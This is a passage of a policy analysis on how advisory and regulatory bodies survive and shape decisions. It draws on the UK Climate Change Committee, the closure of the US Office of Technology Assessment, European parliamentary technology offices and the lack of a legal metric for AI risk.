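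Opponents of separation argue that a regulator cut off from the people who build a technology will lose expertise and influence. The nuclear case only weakly supports the concern about expertise. The regulator lost direct control of the laboratories, but the 1974 law gave it its own research office, and it could pay the laboratories for studies. It had little trouble keeping its influence, because nobody could legally operate a commercial reactor without its licence.

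The decline of American nuclear power, which critics also blame on the separate regulator, was well under way by the regulator's first year. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only about four in 1975, the year the regulator began work, as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. Later rules certainly added to the cost of reactors. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, which suggests many legislators thought it had become too cautious.

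An office that can only advise would lose more than a regulator by being separated from the ministry that promotes the technology. A regulator with licensing power can demand information from hostile companies, while an advisory office often depends on companies' goodwill and on what colleagues tell it. An advisory office might learn more inside the ministry, but it would also be easier to silence. One compromise is for the safety office to share the ministry's building and experts but have its own head and budget line, and the right to publish without the minister's approval.

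Japan's experience suggests that physical closeness to experts is not enough. Until 2012, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The agency had ample access to expertise but too little reason to use it against the ministry's policy. The parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, and Japan created a separate authority.

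Technology ministries that do not license anything can face a milder form of this pressure. Freeguard's complaints about DSIT included its deference to American technology companies and enthusiasm for AI. That is one critic's opinion, and testing it would require comparing the department's decisions with its safety advice.

### Ministries and guardians compared

Ministries and guardians of future generations have nearly opposite strengths.

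| | Technology ministries | Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Three British ministries lasted two to six years each | Four of eight closed, in 82 years of combined operation |
| Money | DSIT had £13.9 billion for research in 2025–26 | The Welsh commissioner receives £1.6 million a year |
| Independence | The minister serves at the prime minister's pleasure | The head usually has a fixed term and no party role |
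| Attention to the long term | One aim among several, often behind growth | The main task |

The British record makes ministries look very fragile. Besides the Ministry of Technology and DSIT, Britain had a Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills, which lasted from 2007 to 2009. Together with Germany's digital ministry, which is still open, these ministries had three closures in about 13 ministry-years, or 23 per 100, compared with 4.9 per 100 for guardians.

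But the ministries' rate depends heavily on which bodies are included. It falls to about 6.5 per 100 if we include Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, which lasted from 1916 to 1965 without a cabinet minister of its own. It falls to 3 per 100 if we also include Germany's federal research ministry, which began in 1955 as a ministry for atomic affairs and still exists under another name, though its 1994 merger with the education ministry would count as a closure under a stricter definition. The evidence shows that British prime ministers readily break up technology ministries, but it doesn't show that such ministries are fragile everywhere.

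The difference in money is real but easy to exaggerate. Most of DSIT's research budget went to universities, research councils and laboratories, so the department could not spend it on whatever its minister thought important for the future. The budget still got the department people's attention, which the Welsh commissioner has to win through argument and publicity.

When a government closes a ministry, another body usually takes over its work. British research funding and digital services continued after DSIT closed, as industrial policy had after the Ministry of Technology closed. Sweden's minister for the future had almost no functions to hand over, so the work largely ended with the post. A minister without a department is therefore as exposed to politics as a ministry, but has as little means to act as a guardian does.

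Ministries may not lose a long-term purpose when they close, because many never had a strong one. DSIT's founders wanted Britain to be a "science and technology superpower by 2030", then only seven years away. The Ministry of Technology had become mainly an industry department before it was abolished. The fear that research will now suffer is still reasonable. Vivienne Stern, the head of Universities UK, warned of "immense pressure" inside a business department to move money towards today's priorities. The test will be whether basic research's share of the £86 billion falls in the coming years.

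The guardians' record fits the opposite pattern better. The Welsh commissioner and the Hungarian deputy have kept their purpose with modest budgets or borrowed staff. Hungary's original ombudsman and Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had far more staff and did not last, but two cases are too few to show that staff size was the reason. Canada's environment commissioner has partly avoided the choice by drawing on the Auditor General's money and trained investigators.

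## Making other departments respond

Other departments will make most of the decisions that affect a cross-cutting concern, wherever a government places the office responsible for it. Suppose a climate office asks the housing department to stop approving new homes on flood plains. The housing minister has promised a set number of homes by the next election, and flood plains are flat, cheap and close to towns. If the homes flood in 20 years, the environment department will pay for the defences and insurers will pay for the repairs. Housing officials may agree with the request and still refuse it, because accepting it would make the minister's promise harder to keep and save their department no money.

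CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025) compares the advice of the Climate Change Committee, the UK government's independent climate adviser, with ministers' written replies. Ministers were more likely to reject advice on cutting emissions when it was addressed to a department with no legal responsibility for climate change.

### Six ways to bind a department

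A founder can make it harder for departments to refuse. The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | What a department must do | How it can comply and change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory consultation | Ask the office before deciding | Ask once the decision is settled in practice |
| Impact statement | Publish the likely effects of its plan | Write a long study that supports the plan |
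| Published scorecard | Accept a public grade | Improve the graded figure and nothing else |
| Duty to respond | Answer advice by a deadline | Accept it "in principle" |
| Numerical target in law | Stay within a figure | Rely on optimistic forecasts |
| Control over money | Get approval before spending | Split a project into parts too small to need approval |

Consultation works best when the law fixes its timing, because an office that first sees a draft policy the week before the announcement can object to it but has no time to suggest an alternative.

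The best-known law on impact statements is the US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970. It requires a federal agency that plans a major project to publish a study of the environmental effects. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the law forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency can go ahead with even an unwise project once it has honestly described the damage. Opponents can still sue over anything the study leaves out, so agencies protect themselves by writing very long ones. In the 2010s a full impact statement took about four and a half years on average.

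Scorecards are much cheaper. From 2001 the White House budget office graded US agencies' management every quarter in red, yellow or green. Agency heads had reason to care because the same office reviewed their budgets. An office without that leverage depends on journalists or members of parliament paying attention to the grades.

A duty to respond, which Welsh public bodies also have, stops a department from ignoring advice but not from giving an empty answer. About 30% of British ministers' replies to the Climate Change Committee were non-committal. A numerical target is harder to evade because outsiders can check whether it has been met. If the law limited the number of homes at high risk of flooding, for example, a minister's failure would be much easier to see than if the minister had only promised to take flood risk seriously.

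Control over money is the strongest way to make other departments respond. Germany's digital ministry has some of this control because it can veto other ministries' IT projects. Few founders will get it for a long-term office, since finance ministries guard it closely. A more realistic aim is to persuade the finance ministry not to approve certain projects until it has seen the office's advice.

### How the Climate Change Act works

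Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 combines several of these instruments. Two campaigners at Friends of the Earth drafted the original bill in 2005, and 412 members of parliament backed the campaign for it, according to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025). The Labour government resisted the bill until the Conservative leader, David Cameron, supported it. Cameron wanted an independent body that could adjust the targets, but Labour kept that power for ministers and Parliament and made the Climate Change Committee an adviser.

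The Act originally required the UK to cut greenhouse gas emissions 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. Theresa May's Conservative government raised this to 100%, or net zero, in 2019. A target so far away puts little pressure on current ministers, so the Act also requires carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's total emissions over five years.

For example, the fifth budget allows 1,725 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, from 2028 to 2032, an average of 345 million tonnes a year. If a cold winter pushed emissions to 365 million tonnes in the first year, the country would have to average 340 million over the other four to stay within the budget.

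The process has five steps:

1. The committee recommends the level of a budget that will start about 12 years later.
2. The government proposes a level. It can depart from the advice but must explain why, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the result.
3. The responsible minister publishes a plan that is capable of meeting the budget.
4. By the end of June each year, the committee reports to Parliament on progress.
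5. The government replies by 15 October.

*10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, 2018) gives two reasons for setting budgets so early: investors get notice, and MPs worry less about the immediate effect on their constituents. But the MPs who vote for a limit seldom have to impose the measures it requires. The Act also sets no firm deadline for the plan in step 3, and the government took 15 months to produce its plan for the fifth budget.

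The fixed dates have still constrained unwilling ministers. Owen Paterson, a climate sceptic, was environment secretary when the first national programme for adapting to climate change was due. One of his former officials recalled that having him as minister meant a lot more work, but the department published the programme in July 2013 because the law required it.

The committee's annual report also rates the country's progress toward its carbon budgets. In June 2026, the committee judged the country well on track for the budget that ends in 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026). For the 2033 to 2037 budget, only about three-fifths of the necessary emissions cuts had plans that the committee considered credible or at worst somewhat risky.

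### What the court cases achieved

The Act contains no penalties, but campaigners can ask a court to decide whether a minister has obeyed it, and they have won twice. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the government's plan for the sixth budget unlawful because it did not explain in enough detail how the country would meet the target. The policies that officials could quantify added up to only about 95% of the required cuts. In May 2024 the court rejected the revised plan because the minister had approved it without enough information about the risk that policies would fall short.

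Both cases depended on the numerical target, because a judge can check whether a list of policies adds up to the legal figure without having a view on individual policies such as heat pumps. A law as broadly worded as the Welsh one has no figure to check policies against.

The campaigners won a better-documented plan, but this did not guarantee lower emissions. A court can make ministers explain the basis for their plan, but ministers still choose the policies. The government published its third attempt in October 2025, and the committee found that it projected slower emissions cuts from road transport and buildings than the plan the court had rejected.

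### Whether the committee changed decisions

For the 2018 report, Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan of the London School of Economics interviewed 33 officials, politicians, business representatives and experts. Most thought that the Act had made climate policy better informed and more regular. They credited it with much of the rise in low-carbon electricity, from 20% of generation in 2008 to 45% in 2016, though they disagreed about how much was due to European Union rules. The Act's influence on other departments was uneven, and two interviewees saw little effect on thinking in the housing ministry. *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (2021), the team's journal article on expert interviews, reports that interviewees disagreed about whether the Act protected enough against political backsliding.

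Interviews are useful for learning how an office works from day to day, but they are weak evidence of its effect. Most of the interviewees had spent years on climate policy and may have overrated a law they had helped to make or apply. Fankhauser is a former member of the committee, as the report discloses. Emissions had also been falling since well before 2008, partly because power stations had switched from coal to gas.

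The second study relies on written records rather than memory. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used the committee's analysis, and they used it more over time. The study found little sign that governments cited the committee merely to justify what they had already decided. It concluded that the committee was mainly a "knowledge broker", a source of information that all sides trusted.

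However, the two studies disagree about floods. The second finds that the committee influenced debates about spending on flood defences, while most interviewees in the first did not believe that the Act had materially influenced the flooding debate. Fankhauser and colleagues call that judgement perhaps harsh, because the committee's advisers on adaptation had become respected commentators on flood policy. The two methods may also measure different things, because parliamentary records show how often politicians used the committee's work, but not whether it changed their minds or the outcome of the debate.

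The committee's record looks weaker when judged by ministers' replies. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the government's answers to 592 of the 700 recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020. Ministers accepted 23%, almost none of them in full, and rejected nearly half. They were less likely to accept advice on cutting emissions if it included a figure or a deadline. An office could therefore raise its acceptance rate by making vaguer recommendations, which is a good reason not to judge it by that rate.

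Dudley and Lorenzoni's *Advising national climate policy makers* found that nearly half of the 700 recommendations were repeats. Repetition seemed to help. Ministers were nearly five times more likely to accept advice on adaptation if the committee had given it before. They may have given in to the committee's persistence, or the committee may have kept asking until they had other reasons to agree.

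These figures exclude the committee's most important advice, which is on the level of each carbon budget. Governments have generally accepted these limits for the distant future but rejected much of the committee's advice on what to do now.

The most persuasive evidence of influence is the fourth budget, in 2011. The Treasury led departments across government in opposing the level the committee had recommended. Parliament adopted that level anyway, and the opponents won only a promise to review it. The government confirmed the level in 2014. Finance ministries rarely lose arguments about cost, and the Act helped by forcing a decision that year and requiring ministers to justify any departure from the advice. But Cameron, the prime minister, had campaigned for the Act, and a less committed leader might have sided with the Treasury.

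### The end of the consensus

In 2008 no more than five MPs voted against the Climate Change Act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. The Conservative Party's *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025) also proposes abolishing the committee, which it calls "unaccountable", and freeing ministers from lawsuits over carbon targets. Theresa May called her own party's plan a "catastrophic mistake", The Independent reported. Reform UK, which was leading the polls at the time, also wanted to drop net zero.

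The complaint about the committee is weak, since elected politicians set the targets and ministers reject about half of its other recommendations. The complaint about lawsuits is more serious, because a legal target lets judges send a minister's plan back, and a voter who thinks the target is wrong may reasonably object. But the Act's supporters can reply that Parliament chose the target and can change it.

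The seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, showed how much the parties had come to disagree. It limits emissions to about 87% below their 1990 level. The Commons approved it in June 2026 by 329 votes to 93, with the Conservatives and Reform opposed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The day before, the Lords had voted by a majority of one for a motion regretting it. In September the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) said that the consensus "has broken down", and blamed a gas price shock and the cost of living.

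Anderson describes a dilemma in *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*. If long-term institutions need the support of every party, they may have to avoid the questions that divide the parties, which are often the important ones. Carbon budgets postponed this problem by letting parties agree on an emissions limit while they argued about fracking, wind farms and nuclear power. That was easier when most of the cuts came from power stations than it is now that they have to come from people's cars and boilers.

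### Why the Sustainable Development Commission closed

When the Act passed, Britain already had another environmental adviser, the Sustainable Development Commission. Tony Blair's government had created it in 2000 to advise on reconciling economic, social and environmental goals, and it later began to check how well departments kept their own sustainability promises. After the 2010 election, the new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats kept the Climate Change Committee but withdrew the commission's funding, saying it wanted to save money. The commission closed in 2011.

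| | Sustainable Development Commission | Climate Change Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 60 | About 30 in 2018 |
| Funding | Government | Government |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| Main measure | None | Tonnes of greenhouse gases |
| Government's duty to reply | None in law | By 15 October each year |

The difference in law fits the outcome well. Ministers could close the commission by ending its funding, but they would have needed Parliament's agreement to abolish the committee. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, founded in 1970 and also without a statute, closed at the same time. But the coalition also abolished the Audit Commission, which did have a statute, so a statute alone would not have saved a body that ministers were determined to close.

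In 2010, cross-party backing probably mattered at least as much as the law. Cameron had wanted to make the committee more powerful, so he could hardly abolish it. The next Conservative government will be a better test of the law, because the committee would then have its statute but not the governing party's support. A general election is due by August 2029.

It is harder to tell whether organised supporters protected the committee. Energy companies and investors valued carbon budgets as a long-term signal, while few businesses had a direct stake in the commission's work because its subject was so broad. But the coalition never seriously tried to close the committee, so these supporters did not have to defend it.

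The numerical target seems to explain the committee's influence better than it explains the committee's survival. The Act sets no such target for adapting to climate change. The government must assess the risks and publish a programme every five years, but it does not have to reduce any risk by a given amount. Fankhauser and colleagues' interviewees struggled to name any concrete adaptation work that the Act had caused. The comparison is imperfect because work on adaptation started later and the team that advised on it had about a third of the main committee's budget.

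### A dedicated office or a duty on every department

When the coalition closed the commission, it said it would "mainstream" sustainable development by making it part of every department's work. There is a good argument for this. Departments control the budgets and know their own subjects. A separate office lets them treat the long term as somebody else's job, and its staff can examine only a small share of what departments do. If the housing department had its own duty to reduce flood risk, the officials who draw up its plans would have to think about floods from the start.

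The usual reply is that a duty lapses when everyone shares it and no one in particular is responsible. Nobody loses a promotion when the work doesn't happen, so a busy department drops it first. Closing the commission also removed the staff who had been checking departments' promises. A parliamentary committee could still ask questions, but it had many other subjects to cover. In Wales, Anderson writes, news of the closure increased support for a watchdog, which became the Future Generations Commissioner.

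Germany tried a much stronger version of the departmental duty. Its 2019 climate law gave each ministry a yearly emissions limit for its sector, such as transport or buildings. A ministry that missed its limit had three months to propose a remedy, and an independent council of experts checked the figures. Transport missed its limit, and in 2022 the council judged the ministry's proposals plainly inadequate. In 2024 the governing coalition changed the law so that good results in one sector could make up for bad results in another.

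The German duty put pressure on a minister, which is more than most duties on departments achieve. But an outside body had to establish that the ministry had failed, and the government weakened the duty once it became inconvenient. A founder can combine the two approaches. Each department can have its own duty and a named official responsible for it, while a small independent office checks and publishes the results.

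### The missing number for AI risk

Greenhouse gases are unusually well suited to a legal target. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a lorry or a boiler, so a government can add up emissions across the economy and divide the total among departments. Scientists can also estimate how much warming a given total will cause.

Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed unit of this kind. Governments can measure the computing power used to train a model, and the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to identify models that need extra checks. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model below the threshold could also be more dangerous than one above it if, for example, anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. A law could not usefully require the yearly risk of catastrophe to stay below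 0.1%, because experts disagree widely about the current figure and no court could determine who is right.

Parliament could instead set numerical requirements for precautions. It could require the office to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, or give ministers 30 days to answer a formal warning. Courts could enforce such rules. But like the duties on adaptation in the Climate Change Act, they would measure what the government does about the danger, so it could obey all of them while the danger grew.

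## Securing users and money: technology advice in parliaments

The US Office of Technology Assessment was established by statute, had a board split equally between the two parties, and was admired around the world. Congress closed it in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. The office had mostly done what Congress asked of it, so its closure shows that good work may not secure a budget. Several European parliaments copied the office in different forms, and some of those copies are still operating three decades after it closed.

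### How Congress got its own experts

In the 1960s members of Congress had to vote on spacecraft, missile defences and supersonic airliners. Most of the experts who testified worked for the president's departments or hoped to receive the funding. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment more because it wanted advice independent of the president than because it worried about the side effects of technology.

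The original bill let the president appoint four members of the governing board. Representative Jack Brooks warned that the president would control the office, and the House gave the seats to members of Congress instead. It then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118, with 76 Republicans in favour and 79 against. H. R. Gross, a sceptic, asked why the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could not simply hire a few technical experts.

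Under the final act of 1972, six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board and appointed a director for up to six years. A study then went through five stages:

1. The chair of a congressional committee asked for it, usually together with the committee's senior minority member. The board could also ask, as could the director after consulting the board.
2. The board decided whether the office should go ahead.
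3. A small team gathered evidence with the help of contractors and an advisory panel, whose members often disagreed with one another.
4. The team wrote a report that set out several possible policies and their likely effects, without recommending any of them.
5. The board reviewed the report before its release.

A full study usually took one to two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 publications, but that total includes background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings.

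Accounts of the office's size differ because they count different people. Congress capped the number of staff employees at 143 from 1985 to 1995. From 1992, federal budget documents gave higher figures, peaking at 210 in 1993, possibly because officials had started to include contractors. *On the Edge* (1995), a news report from the American Institute of Physics, gives a figure of 190, which is close to this wider count. It also gives the final full-year budget as $21.97 million, of which Congress later took back about $0.7 million.

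### The cost of staying neutral

The office had a bad start. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by 1977 the first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over, and the board's Republican vice-chair had quit. Some board members had their own aides working inside the office. The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of subjects the office might study on its own initiative, and stayed barely a year.

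John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, concentrated on answering committees' questions and stayed out of party disputes. The hardest test came in 1984, when the office published a sceptical paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles and refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the staff of political bias and of disclosing sensitive information. Kunkle writes that the charge of exposing secrets did not hold up, but that the office largely avoided such fights afterwards.

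The office's caution also made it look much like the Congressional Research Service, which already supplied neutral information on request to every member of Congress. According to Kunkle, claiming a more assertive role would have given the Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 a reason to close the office, but if it claimed only to provide timely information, they could ask why Congress needed two such agencies.

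### The votes of 1995

The new majority wanted to shrink government, starting with Congress. Its leaders planned to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. The office accounted for less than 1% of that budget, but closing it would provide about 11% of the cut and let the leaders say they had abolished a whole agency.

Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, said the office duplicated the work of other agencies. Robert Walker, chair of the House Science Committee, complained that its reports often arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform. Other critics still considered it biased towards the Democrats, mainly because of the missile defence paper.

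The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) describes the votes in detail. Its writers were losing their jobs, so their account of the leaders' motives calls for some caution, but the sequence of votes is on the public record.

Packard's subcommittee removed the office's funding. Amo Houghton, a Republican who was due to chair the office's board, proposed keeping a smaller version inside the Library of Congress. The rules for the debate required any such proposal to take its money from elsewhere in the same bill, so Houghton proposed taking it from the Library. The Librarian of Congress then began advising members to vote against the proposal.

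Houghton's amendment won its first vote by a wide margin but needed a second one for procedural reasons. Party leaders told their members to vote against it. The presiding officer closed the second vote with the amendment one vote short, while two supporters were still hurrying down the aisle. After an uproar, the leaders allowed a third vote the next day, and the amendment passed comfortably.

In the Senate, supporters proposed an amendment to fund the office with 1% of the other support agencies' budgets. The Library objected again, and the amendment failed in committee and then on the floor. A committee from both houses had to settle the difference. Its vote on a final attempt to save the office was tied, which counted as a defeat.

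The office closed at the end of September 1995, after completing 61 reports in its last year. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could probably reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board.

### Why Congress closed it

The Congressional Research Service identifies duplication as a central argument in the debate, but that argument looks weak in hindsight. The auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, took over technology assessment in 2002 and published only 16 assessments by April 2020. Those 16 assessments are not comparable with 750 publications of all kinds, but the low number suggests that nobody else had been doing most of this work.

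The complaint that the office was too slow was fairer. Roger Herdman, its last director, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). But staff could testify or publish interim findings during a study, and the new leaders could have ordered shorter studies without closing the office.

Bias explains even less of the decision. Packard himself said the office had "good, solid professionals", and prominent Republicans such as Houghton, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens fought to keep it. The missile defence dispute continued after the office closed, though. At a December 2019 hearing on technology advice, a Republican brought up the Heritage Foundation's old charge that the office had leaked sensitive information, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020).

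In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber treats the office's neutrality as a survival strategy. Experts who serve a single president can prosper by supporting that president's policies. Those who serve a legislature answer to many politicians, and the party now in the minority may later control their budget. On this view, neutrality protected the office from angry partisans but not from leaders who wanted a visible cut. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) also describes the saving as largely symbolic. This explains why the leaders cut such a small sum, but not why they chose this agency.

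The office's small number of users helps to explain that choice. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the office closed for lack of demand, because too few members ever used it. Senator Ernest Hollings had told the Senate that it received far more requests than it could accept. Both can be right, because the office started about 20 projects a year. If a chair and a senior minority member requested each one, only about 40 of the 535 members of Congress could get a study in any year. The office cost an average of about $41,000 per member, including those who had not requested a study.

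The election then removed many of the people familiar with the office. Republicans replaced every Democratic committee chair in January 1995, and Leary reports that the newcomers knew little about the office. Gibbons, by then President Clinton's science adviser, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one."

Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) adds that Congress had wanted the office for power as well as knowledge. Republicans in Congress closed it in 1995, even though they had good reason to want their own experts because they faced a Democratic president whose science adviser had run the office for 14 years. The closure suggests that strengthening Congress as an institution was too general a benefit to protect one agency in a budget fight.

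The office was probably in danger because the leaders wanted a visible cut, and it was an easy choice because it lacked regular users. But one more vote in the final committee might have saved it, in which case scholars would now be explaining its resilience.

### Offices in Britain, Germany and Denmark

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology opened in 1989 with charitable donations, after the government declined to pay for it. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001, after members had been using its work for years. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that a member can read between meetings. Doctoral students on placements, usually paid by their own funders, write many of the briefings, which keeps costs down.

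Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990. It hires a research institute in Karlsruhe to run the office under contracts that normally last five years. Members of the Bundestag's research committee choose the topics, and the parties' representatives try to agree on them unanimously. Full studies often take a year or more, so an office can last even when its work is slow. The German office may be safer because every party has a say in its programme, and because politicians would not get the headline from ending a contract that they would get from closing a government agency.

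The Danish Board of Technology became famous for consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens questioned experts about a technology and wrote their own conclusions. Denmark made the board permanent by law in 1995, and other countries copied its methods, but the government ended its grant in the budget for 2012. The staff carried on as a non-profit foundation that depends on commissions and research projects, so parliament no longer had an adviser with guaranteed public funding.

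The Danish case suggests that citizens' panels may do little to protect an office. Participants attended for only a weekend or two, and few would have noticed if the board had been gone a month later. Most members of parliament could also do their jobs without it.

### Finland's committee of politicians

Finland's Committee for the Future avoids the problem of finding users by having members of parliament do the work. Its 17 members make up 8.5% of parliament. The committee was temporary at first, and parliament made it permanent in 2000. Once each four-year term, the government presents a report on the future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply.

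The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio, in *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020), argue that such a body faces a trade-off between influence and permanence. The committee seldom deals with bills and has no say over the budget, so ministers have little reason to attack it and other committees do not see it as a rival. If it could block a pension reform, for example, governing parties would want to control its agenda, and the cross-party cooperation that sustains it might end.

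This argument fits the committee's history, but a lack of power cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have closed many powerless bodies. Abolishing the committee would take seats and a chair's post away from politicians who could vote against the change. Membership can also influence future leaders. Jyrki Katainen chaired the committee before becoming finance minister in 2007 and prime minister in 2011. The committee had his attention for four years, which few outside experts get from a future prime minister, but nobody can say how he would have governed without that experience.

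### Who would miss the office next month

An office is safer when identifiable people use its work every month, and easier to cut when its benefits are general and its cost is a separate line in one budget. The table compares the cases above and the technology team at the Government Accountability Office on these points.

| Body | Who would soon notice its closure | Source of money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
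| US Office of Technology Assessment | Committee leaders waiting for a study | Its own line in Congress's yearly budget | Closed in 1995 |
| UK parliamentary office | Members and staff who use its briefings | Parliament's own budget | Open since 1989 |
| German parliamentary office | The research committee, with all parties | Contracts of about five years | Open since 1990 |
| US auditor's technology team | Committees that ask for technical help | The auditor's budget | Open in its present form since 2019 |
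| Danish Board of Technology | Partners in its current projects | A yearly state grant | Lost its grant in 2012 |
| Finland's committee | The 17 members who sit on it | Parliament's own budget | Open since 1993 |

The six cases are suggestive but too few to prove the pattern, and nobody has counted the monthly users of all these bodies in the same way. The German office fits the pattern least well because its users wait a long time for each study. Shared control by the parties may substitute for frequent use.

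The Federation of American Scientists draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice must be salient, credible and legitimate to influence decisions. Advice is salient if it bears on the decision at hand and arrives in time, credible if it rests on sound evidence, and legitimate if it comes from a process that all sides accept as fair. They also found that efforts to improve one quality usually harm the others. The US office's long reviews and balanced panels made its reports credible and legitimate, but late.

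An office can divide its time to limit this conflict. Suppose it has ten analysts who each work 220 days a year, or 2,200 days in total. Five large studies of 400 days each would leave only 200 days for anything else. Doing three would free 800 more days, enough to answer 400 questions at two days each. Those answers could reach members who would never request a full study. The three studies would still give the office a purpose that a general research service lacks, and so offer a way out of Kunkle's trap.

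Such an office should also record who makes each request, which party they belong to and how they use the answer. If 80% of requests come from one party, the office can see that it depends too heavily on that party several years before the next change of government. If someone proposes closing the office, its director can also use the record to find a dozen members to ask to object that same afternoon.

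### Four ways to pay for an office

The source of an office's money determines who can close it and how often they get the chance.

| Source | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Elected members keep clear control | One hostile budget can end the office |
| Multi-year grant | Staff can plan long studies | All the risk falls on the renewal date |
| Levy on industry | The money does not compete with schools or hospitals | The office depends on the firms it examines |
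| Shelter in a larger body | A powerful parent defends the budget | The office suffers for its parent's quarrels |

Annual funding gives opponents a chance to cut an office's money every year. If the risk of losing funding were 3% at each yearly vote, the office's chance of lasting 20 years would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With a grant renewed every five years, it would face only four decisions in that time, and if the risk at each were 8%, its chance of lasting would be 0.92⁴, or about 72%. But a renewal attracts more attention than a routine budget, and if the risk at each renewal were above about 14%, the five-year grant would be worse than annual funding.

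A multi-year grant also loses value when prices rise, and a later parliament can usually cancel it. A contract like the German one is harder to cancel early, because the parliament has committed to an outside institute. However, the institute can lose the contract to a competitor, and the parliament may then lose the experience of the institute's staff.

Levies are common for regulators but unusual for advisers to parliaments. American nuclear operators pay fees that cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, yet Congress still votes each year on how much the commission may spend. A levy does not remove the yearly vote unless the law also lets the office keep and spend the income. The British finding that agencies with their own income were somewhat safer is encouraging, but an adviser has less to sell than an agency that issues licences. If four companies pay most of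 a levy, they can complain together about the office's cost whenever they dislike its findings. Fixing the formula in law and having a public body collect the money would weaken that pressure.

The US auditor's technology team began with a pilot worth up to $500,000 on the use of biometrics at borders. In 2019 it became a separate team of 49 people, with plans to grow to as many as 140. Because it was part of an agency with thousands of staff, it could rely on the auditor's reputation and did not have to win its own budget.

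In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to the whole agency. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025) reports that the technology team could have disappeared. The committee's chair objected to what he called the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". The agency had also been investigating whether the White House was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved. Neither the objection nor the investigation concerned technology assessment. Congress's final budget for 2026 kept the agency's funding roughly level, but the House proposed another cut for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who opposed the cut, said it would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs.

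Two sources of money are probably better than one, as long as neither payer can close the office alone. For example, parliament could pay for a core staff while committees buy extra studies from their own budgets. The purchases would also show which committees valued the work.

### Attempts to revive the US office

Supporters have tried to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment for most of the time since it closed. They came closest in 2019, when the House approved $6 million to restart it. The final budget left out that money and gave Congress's auditor $40 million more, part of it for scientific and technical staff. An expert review had advised Congress to build up its existing agencies, partly because members had failed for so long to agree on reviving the office.

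Support then seemed to fade. The Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), which campaigns for a revival, reports that only Democrats sponsored a bill to create a successor, and that its co-sponsors fell from 31 in the Congress of 2021–22 to 11 in the next. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again. After inflation, that would be less than a fifth of the office's budget in its last full year.

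The latest attempt is a bipartisan bill that the Democrat Mark Takano introduced in late October 2026 with four co-sponsors, including the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would rebuild the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers could join the staff for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies.

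The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness. LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* argued that multi-year studies would suit today's Congress even less than they suited Congress in the OTA's time. But the Congressional Research Service already answers questions quickly, so critics could easily call an office that did only that a duplicate. One-year appointments would bring in current knowledge, but members might have to get to know a new expert every year.

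The bill does not specify any funding. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Even if it passes, the new office will need money from the same legislative budget that funds the auditor and the Library of Congress.

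## Protecting the office in law

Congress could close the US Office of Technology Assessment without repealing its founding act, because the act did not protect the office's funding. Other legal protections also block only particular ways of closing an office, and a hostile government can look for another way.

### Seven protections and the ways round them

| Protection | What it prevents | Ways round it |
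|---|---|---|
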